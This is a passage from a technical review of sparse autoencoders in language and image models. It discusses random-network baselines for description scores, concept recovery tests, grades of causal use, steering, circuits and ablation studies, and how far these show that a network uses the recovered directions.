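The scores also did not distinguish good dictionaries from poor ones. On Pythia 1B, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders with only twice as many elements as dimensions and four active latents. These autoencoders explained clearly less variance, but their latents scored about as well as those of the normal dictionaries.

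### What the latents of a random network respond to

Heap and colleagues found a difference in how many tokens activate a latent. They took each latent's strongest examples, added up its activation for each token, and computed the entropy from each token's share of the total. The entropy is 0 bits if all the activation is on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight.

In trained networks, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, it tended to stay low, and many latents responded to only one token, such as "papers", "tasks" or "small". One latent from the fully randomized 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "Christian" regardless of its meaning, both in the name of Hans Christian Andersen and in "Christian leaders".

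A judge can easily predict from a description when a latent like this activates, which helps explain the high scores. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally scored lower. This relation was weaker in the trained network, where some latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. These latents are the best candidates for something the network has learned, but the average score does not distinguish them from the others.

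Some descriptions also miss the pattern entirely. Another latent from the fully randomized model was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Some low scores may therefore be due to a poor description rather than to the latent itself.

### How to interpret the result

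One reading is that the autoencoder recovers sparse structure in the input, which the random network passes on. If x = Da and a layer multiplies x by a matrix W, then Wx = (WD)a, so the layer changes the dictionary elements without changing the code. For example, if W doubles the first number, the element (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8), but a coefficient of 5 stays 5. This argument covers only linear maps, but Heap and colleagues show a small example in which the structure also remains after a random two-layer network with a ReLU.

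A second possibility is that random networks create sparse structure or strengthen it. To test this, Heap and colleagues made artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise. Autoencoders could describe the artificial data with much sparser codes than they needed for the noise. The difference was much smaller after both passed through a random two-layer network, which suggests that such a network produces fairly sparse output from almost any input. Word vectors also looked sparser after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues found some support for both possibilities and did not decide between them.

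The control's layers had their trained weights, but its latents scored much lower because the vector for a token changed at every occurrence. Sparse structure that a network creates from noise has no stable connection to words, so no description of the text could predict it. High scores therefore seem to require a consistent vector for each token, which random networks have. Random layers may still make individual tokens easier to separate.

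A third reading is that the score correctly shows that a latent for "papers" is easy to describe, but that ease of description is not evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues now emphasize this reading. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggested that sparse autoencoders provide limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. In the later version, they say explicitly that the result does not show that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features.

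Some evidence supports this defence of autoencoders. The entropy measure separated trained from random networks, as did the share of stable latents in experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026). The dictionary element for "left" that Yun and colleagues studied singled out the verb only after several layers, which a latent tied to one token could not do.

### Scores for image networks

Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) adapted the simulation test to sparse autoencoders for image networks. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and used a captioning model to describe every square. They then gave a language model the captions and a latent's activations for five strongly activating images, and it described what the latent responds to. The language model used this description to predict the latent's activations on ten new images, five strongly activating and five random, from their captions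 alone.

They applied this to three image networks and three sets of photographs, which gives nine averages for each type of autoencoder. The table shows the ranges.

| Autoencoder | Latents active | Variance explained | Average score (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | about 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | about 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | about 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

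Good reconstruction did not guarantee a good description. But a code with half of its latents active is hardly sparse, so the first row is weak evidence about sparse dictionaries. Matching pursuit was much sparser than the others and generally scored better.

The low scores may also be partly due to the captions, which leave out visual detail. Errors by the captioner, the describer or the judge also lower the result. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions in one setup, the score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions did carry relevant information. In a survey, 16 people did the same tasks for two latents. Their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 across 14 images, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

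They also compared this score with six other common measures, including sparsity, reconstruction and the overlap between elements. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and only one of those had the expected sign. A dictionary that looks good on one measure may therefore look poor on another. Shuffling the captions shows that the score depends on what is in the picture, but it doesn't replace a random-network control, because an untrained image network might still pass the test.

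### Tests with a known target

Other tests start from a property the researcher has chosen and labelled. In a concept recovery test, the researcher looks for a latent that is active exactly when the property is present. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are in French, and the best latent is active on 80 of the French texts and 20 of the others. Then 80% of the texts it is active on are French, and it is active on 80% of the French texts, so its F1 score is 0.8.

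The usual comparison is a linear probe trained on the labelled activations. If the probe finds 95 of the 100 French texts and wrongly includes five others, its F1 score is 0.95. If the best single latent scores lower, the dictionary may have lost the information or divided it among several latents. To find out which, the researcher can train a second classifier on the five most useful latents. If it also reaches 0.95, the dictionary kept the information but divided it among those latents.

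Results from earlier sections suggest that dictionaries often preserve information better than they isolate it. On Gemma 2 2B, classifiers did almost as well with the whole code of a TopK autoencoder as with raw activations. But in Mencattini and colleagues' tests on an image network, the best single latents fell far short of a linear classifier. The tasks and measures differ, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

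A dictionary that performs worse than a probe has a serious problem if the user wants a detector and has labels. This is a weaker objection to using the dictionary for discovery, because a probe can find only a property the researcher has already thought of.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released SAEBench, a broad public benchmark for sparse autoencoders, in December 2024. Heap and colleagues based part of their evaluation code on it. Other researchers have tested whether latents capture facts or can be used to make a model forget a concept. SynthSAEBench allows a stricter test because it uses artificial activations whose true features are all known, but success there may not carry over to a language model.

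Tests with labelled concepts need a random baseline too. In a random transformer, a latent that responds to one token could do very well on a concept that depends on one word. Success would suggest that the network had computed something only if the concept depended on context, as the use of "left" as a verb does.

### What a failed test looks like

Ringach's 2002 comparison showed a clear failure in vision. The recorded cells had receptive field shapes that the model lacked, and redescribing the model's units could not remove the mismatch, so modellers had to change the model. Rehn and Sommer changed the penalty, while Bornschein and colleagues changed the rule for combining elements. Both changes produced more round fields, so this evidence alone cannot show which one is right.

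Vision researchers can also be wrong about what their theory predicts. Berkes and colleagues found that V1 activity in young ferrets became less sparse as they matured, which seemed to contradict sparse coding. Zylberberg and DeWeese then showed that activity in their model could become more or less sparse during training, depending on its starting values, and that the final receptive fields matched those of macaque cells equally well in both cases. The ferret recordings therefore did not refute sparse coding, and a rise in sparseness would not have strongly supported it.

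For a dictionary of activations, a low description score is harder to interpret. The latent may have no clear meaning, or the language model may have described it badly, as with "Stark". A high score is also weak evidence as long as random networks get similar scores. A failure would be most informative if the dictionary of a trained network did no better than that of a random one on a measure known to respond to training. Heap and colleagues did not use such a measure, so their result counts mainly against the score.

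Olshausen and Field's 1996 tests on artificial images were a simple version of this control. They showed that the method does not produce localized edges from just any data, so the edges come from the photographs. Recordings from V1 provide separate evidence about the brain. For a latent, the nearest equivalent to such a recording is to change the activation along its dictionary element and measure the effect on the network's output.

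## Whether the network uses the recovered directions

If an experimenter silences a cell in V1, the cell's coefficient in the sparse coding theory goes to zero, and other cells can respond to the change. An SAE latent has no such physical counterpart, so a researcher has to change many entries of the activation at once to alter it, and a later layer may respond to any of them. A change in the output therefore does not show that the network had a variable matching the latent.

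### Four grades of use

The claim that a network uses a direction can mean at least four things, from weakest to strongest:

- **Decodable:** someone with access to the activation can work out a property of the input from it.
- **Steerable:** moving the activation along the direction changes the network's behaviour.
- **Necessary:** removing the direction damages one specific behaviour and leaves others mostly intact.
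- **Read:** later weights respond to this direction itself, rather than to another one that overlaps it.

Hu and colleagues give examples of information that is decodable but apparently unused. Researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize the object. In language models, a probe's accuracy on a property does not reliably track how much the model's behaviour depends on that property.

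Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An experiment can show that behaviour depends on a direction without showing what the direction contributes.

### When the latent only overlaps the direction read

Suppose an activation has two entries and later layers read only the first, so the direction they read is (1, 0). A sparse autoencoder instead returns the element (0.6, 0.8). Steering by 5 along this element adds (3, 4) to the activation, which raises the value they read by 3. Removing the element can also change that value. If the activation is (3, 4), the latent's coefficient is 5, and subtracting its contribution lowers the value from 3 to 0.

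The latent passes both tests although the network does not read it. Other changes of the same length reveal the mismatch.

| Change to the activation | Change along the latent's element | Change in the value read |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) | +5 | +3 |
| 5 × (0, 1) = (0, 5) | +4 | 0 |
| 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (4, −3) | 0 | +4 |
| 5 × (1, 0) = (5, 0) | +3 | +5 |

Most steering experiments make only the first of these changes and compare it with a step in a random direction. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the direction the network reads, so a step of 5 moves the value by only about 0.2. The same step along a latent with a cosine of 0.6 moves it by 3. A larger effect than a random direction therefore shows that the latent overlaps something the network reads, but not that the network reads the latent itself.

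The latent for "short" in Chanin and colleagues' study of absorption is a real example of this. Removing it seems to have changed the model's answer about the first letter only because the latent's dictionary element overlaps the direction for S.

### Steering with a latent

The best-known steering result comes from Templeton and colleagues, who found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held this latent at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge.

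This latent is clearly steerable, and the effect matches its description. But the experiment does not show that the latent is closely aligned with the direction the network uses, because at ten times the normal strength, an element with a cosine of only 0.1 to that direction has as much effect as a perfectly aligned one at normal strength. The experiment also does not show what the latent does in ordinary text, where its value is much lower.

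### Circuits made of latents

A circuit is a small part of a network that is responsible for one behaviour. Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, in which the parts are SAE latents, and used them to edit a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies but relied on gender. Removing latents that a person judged irrelevant to the profession reduced this reliance, which suggests that the classifier's bias depended on directions overlapping those latents.

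Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied the method to Gemma 2 2B on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. They proceeded as follows:

1. They inserted an autoencoder after each of the 26 layers and added its reconstruction error back, so that the model's output stayed the same.
2. They paired each prompt with an altered one that has a different answer, such as another sum in the same format.
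3. They estimated each latent's influence by multiplying the difference in its value between the two prompts by the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability, averaged over five points between the prompts. If the value falls from 4 to 1 and the average gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is −1.5.
4. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of latents with the largest estimates. The task's circuit consists of the latents that they kept for at least half of the prompts.
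5. They set the whole circuit to zero and measured the model's accuracy on new prompts.

Removing a task's own circuit eliminated the model's accuracy on addition and reduced it by 55% to 72% on three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26% to 31%. The circuits are therefore necessary to some degree, but far from perfectly specific to their tasks.

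On average across all six tasks, a task lost 28.3% more of its original accuracy when its own circuit of latents was removed than when another task's was. The difference was 29.7% for circuits of individual MLP neurons and about zero for circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Circuits of latents were therefore much more task-specific than circuits of large components, but no more so than circuits of neurons, which latents are supposed to improve on.

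The latent circuits looked more compact, averaging 226 latents against 2,242 neurons, but much of this difference comes from the selection rule. Li and Subramani kept 10% of all 239,616 neurons in the model, but only 10% of the roughly 11,000 to 31,000 latents whose values differed between the two prompts.

A task's circuit also leaves out most of what matters for any one prompt. On average, 17.3% of a prompt's selected latents belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons. In one task, the model must complete a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name. Removing the 256 latents in that task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top 10% of latents lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the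 shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that determine the name vary from prompt to prompt.

### Tracing links with transcoders

An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one point in the network but not the computation that follows. A transcoder is a related tool that takes the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output y:

y ≈ b + Σ ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ)dᵢ

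Each latent has weights wᵢ that read from the residual stream and an element dᵢ that it writes back. If an earlier latent j has the value aⱼ, it adds aⱼdⱼ to the stream. Leaving out normalization, this changes the input to a later latent i by

aⱼ(wᵢ·dⱼ)

With aⱼ = 5, dⱼ = (0.6, 0.8) and wᵢ = (1, 0), the change is 3. If wᵢ is (0.8, −0.6), the change is zero. A researcher can use this calculation to find which later latents take input from an earlier one. This addresses the strongest grade of use directly, but only inside the replacement, because the weights wᵢ belong to the transcoder. The original MLP may compute a similar output from other directions.

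Researchers therefore check the links by intervening on the original network. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The links led from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and then to latents that promote the answer "Austin". When they replaced the contribution of the Texas latents with that of California latents, the model answered "Sacramento".

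This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the hypothesis about what the latents do predicted the new answer. It supports a causal role for the group of latents. But the replacement could work through a direction that only partly overlaps with the group, so it does not show that the model uses each latent separately. Lindsey and colleagues also report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

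### Removing latents for single tokens

A latent that responds to a single word is the easiest kind to test, because its description implies an obvious prediction. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed such latents one at a time from several language models and recorded the change in the model's logit for the word (its score before conversion to probabilities). For comparison, they removed other latents with similar average values from the same dictionary.

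The experiment covered every layer in seven pairings of a model with an SAE family (a set of autoencoders trained with the same recipe). In 178 of the 208 layers, removing single-token latents lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the comparison latents.

The table also shows how often a word roughly kept its rank among the possible next tokens after the removal. To find the rank, Cho and colleagues applied the model's output weights directly to the edited activation. A word counted if its new rank was at most twice the old one, so it could fall from 10th to 20th place and still count.

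| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Words that kept their rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

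The effects are consistent but often small. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, removing a latent lowered the logit of the associated word by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. If the other logits stay the same, this lowers the odds of the word by 2% and 23%, respectively. Early removals disrupted later layers more. Removal changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of the latents for numbers, but for only 13% of those for ordinary nouns, the largest group.

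Part of the drop may occur because Cho and colleagues chose latents whose elements point towards the vector of one input token. Gemma models use the same vectors to score output tokens, so removing such an element from a late layer lowers that token's score almost automatically. To check this, they compared the latents with others similarly aligned with a token's vector. The difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases they tested.

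Another limitation is that the test measures only the score for "papers" as the next word. Where a latent for "papers" is active, that word has usually just occurred, so the latent may matter more for predicting the words that tend to follow it. The test would miss this effect.

The results therefore show that single-token latents have specific effects, but the title's "causally necessary" is a strong description of them, because a significant drop in one logit does not show that a behaviour fails without the latent.

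### Dictionaries that give different answers

Cho and colleagues describe the Llama Scope latents as locally redundant, because removing one hardly changes the word's rank. But they tested Llama Scope only on Llama-based models and Gemma Scope only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models. Comparisons within one model are more informative. On Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK latents produced significant drops in twice as many layers as Gemma Scope latents. For 627 pairs of latents matched by token, the BatchTopK latents also had larger effects on later layers.

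The activation function does not seem to explain this. When Cho and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders of the same width on the same layer, JumpReLU latents had slightly larger effects. The researchers suspect that other parts of the training recipe are responsible. Since the network is the same, some of the variation in how important a given word's latent appears must come from the dictionary.

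If removing a latent has only a small effect, its information may still be important, because other directions may carry the same information. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in mice. When researchers briefly silenced a motor planning area in either half of the brain, the other half quickly restored its activity afterwards. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The equivalent test in a language model is to simultaneously remove all the latents that carry the same word.

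Removal can also exaggerate a part's importance. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song area disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same area recover. The sudden silencing seems to disturb other areas that could function without it. In transformers, later components partly compensate for a removed attention head, by an amount that varies between inputs.

### One latent with different effects

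Subtracting a latent always moves the activation along the same line, but later layers can turn this into different changes in the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how consistent these changes are, using three autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. For each prompt that activated a latent, they ran the model on the reconstruction with and without that latent. They took the difference between the two sets of logits as the latent's effect on that prompt.

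One measure is the average cosine between a latent's effects on the output for different prompts. If the latent always changes the output in the same direction, the average is 1. If it changes the output in one direction on two prompts and in a perpendicular direction on two others, two of the six pairs of effects have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of 0, so the average is 1/3.

The first latents studied help the model change which country it associates with a city. The table covers the latents with at least eight measurable effects.

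| Autoencoder | Latents | One consistent direction | A few shared dimensions | No clear structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% | 85.8% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% | 61.5% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% | 69.2% |

Consistent directions were extremely rare. But the selection procedure had chosen 12,900 latents, about a fifth of the ReLU dictionary, to control a single attribute. Many of these latents may contribute only a little to that attribute, which could make their effects look irregular. The exact shares also depend on the thresholds Hoang and colleagues chose for each category.

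They also looked for latents that support operations on the prompt, by selecting those active on at least 90% of a task's examples. They then removed all the latents in each group at once at the last position of the prompt, using only examples the model had answered correctly. These are the results for the TopK autoencoder.

| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing similar latents |
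|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a random sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matching words to labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing rules with invented words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating words | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The comparison groups were the same size and had similar activity. Removing the selected groups did more damage in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, although the drops were smaller with ReLU. This is some of the clearest evidence that a few latents can strongly affect a behaviour. It only partly meets the "necessary" grade, because Hoang and colleagues did not test whether removing one task's latents spared unrelated behaviours. Several of the latents recurred across tasks, so they may support something more general.

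Yet individual latents from these groups hardly ever had a consistent effect. Of 239 selections across the tasks and autoencoders, only three had effects along a single direction, and another three had effects that shared a few dimensions. This is compatible with the removal results because a latent can do the same job in two prompts while affecting the output in different directions. For example, removing a latent that signals that the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt would lower the logit for "apple" in one prompt and for "car" in another.

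An inconsistent effect is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a latent. Inconsistency is a more serious problem for steering, where a researcher wants to predict how the output will change.

### Latents that predict mistakes

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, asked whether latents that predict a model's mistakes also influence them. They tested two small Gemma 3 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from the latents at the end of the prompt. Given one wrong answer and one right one, the classifier would rate the wrong answer as more likely to be wrong about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

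A latent might predict mistakes only because it responds to something else, such as a particular prompt format. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore rejected latents that depended strongly on the option letters, the prompt template, the order of the answers or simple properties of the text. They then kept 55 latents, mostly ones whose elements pointed clearly towards either the logit of the correct answer or that of the strongest wrong answer. They tried setting each latent's value to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by three different amounts.

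Editing the selected latents in the question or the answer options moved the gap between the right answer's logit and the strongest wrong one's by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active latents. The edits corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random latents. The selected latents are therefore steerable in a weak sense, but across 41,280 edits they turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones.

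At the last token of the prompt, the selected latents had less influence than random ones. Even at the question and options, raising a latent further steadily widened the gap between the logits in only about half of the cases.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false answers. Editing its latents moved the gap by 1.76 on average, far more than editing the latents they had selected themselves. But 95.5% of the latents in its classifier failed their check for dependence on format or text, and the edits did not correct significantly more answers. So a latent can predict mistakes and strongly affect the output without causing the mistakes. However, these experiments changed one latent at a time, so they do not rule out a cause spread over many latents.

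### Simpler tools and the case for discovery

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared ways of steering Gemma 2 models towards a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training of the model, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents were not competitive. This shows that the latents are poor tools for steering, but not that the network ignores them. In the example with two numbers, (1, 0) steers better than (0.6, 0.8), but both have an effect.

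In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on practical tasks. Linear probes on raw activations detected harmful intent in users' messages better than probes on SAE latents did, especially for kinds of message missing from the training data. The team then lowered the priority of its SAE research. Its leader discussed the evidence and the method's biggest problems in a talk at Stanford that May, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2025). The probe comparison measures what can be decoded from the activations and how well that carries over to new data, but it does not test whether the model itself uses either probe's direction.

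A stronger objection to the claim that the network uses these directions comes from a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Hoang and colleagues. It tested autoencoders whose encoders or elements stayed at their random starting values, and found that they could be used to edit a model's behaviour about as well as fully trained ones. If elements that training never adjusted can pass an intervention test, passing it is weak evidence that training has found the variables the network itself uses.

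Li and Subramani also question whether latents are the right units for circuits. They cite work by Arora and colleagues in which circuits of ordinary MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits of latents. Neurons are also part of the network itself, so a researcher does not have to show that they exist.

Defenders reply that the steering results depend on the choice of latents. Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish latents that mainly reflect patterns in the input from latents that have an understandable effect on the output. The examples that activate a latent reveal the first kind better than the second. A researcher who chooses latents by their descriptions may therefore pick ones that steer badly, even if the dictionary contains better ones. This is a good reply to the claim that no latent can steer, but selecting latents for their effects makes successful steering less informative about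 the dictionary as a whole.

Others, including Peng and colleagues (2025), accept that latents are poor tools for acting on known concepts but recommend them for finding unknown ones. When there are no labels to train a probe on, researchers can get ideas about what to look for from the examples that activate a latent most strongly.

Discovering a concept requires only the weakest grade of use at first. A latent with the element (0.6, 0.8) can lead a researcher to a concept even if the network reads (1, 0). The researcher can then collect examples of the concept, find other directions that represent it, and compare their effects on the output. The latent alone may be enough to learn something about the texts, but the researcher needs the further tests to support a claim about how the model works.
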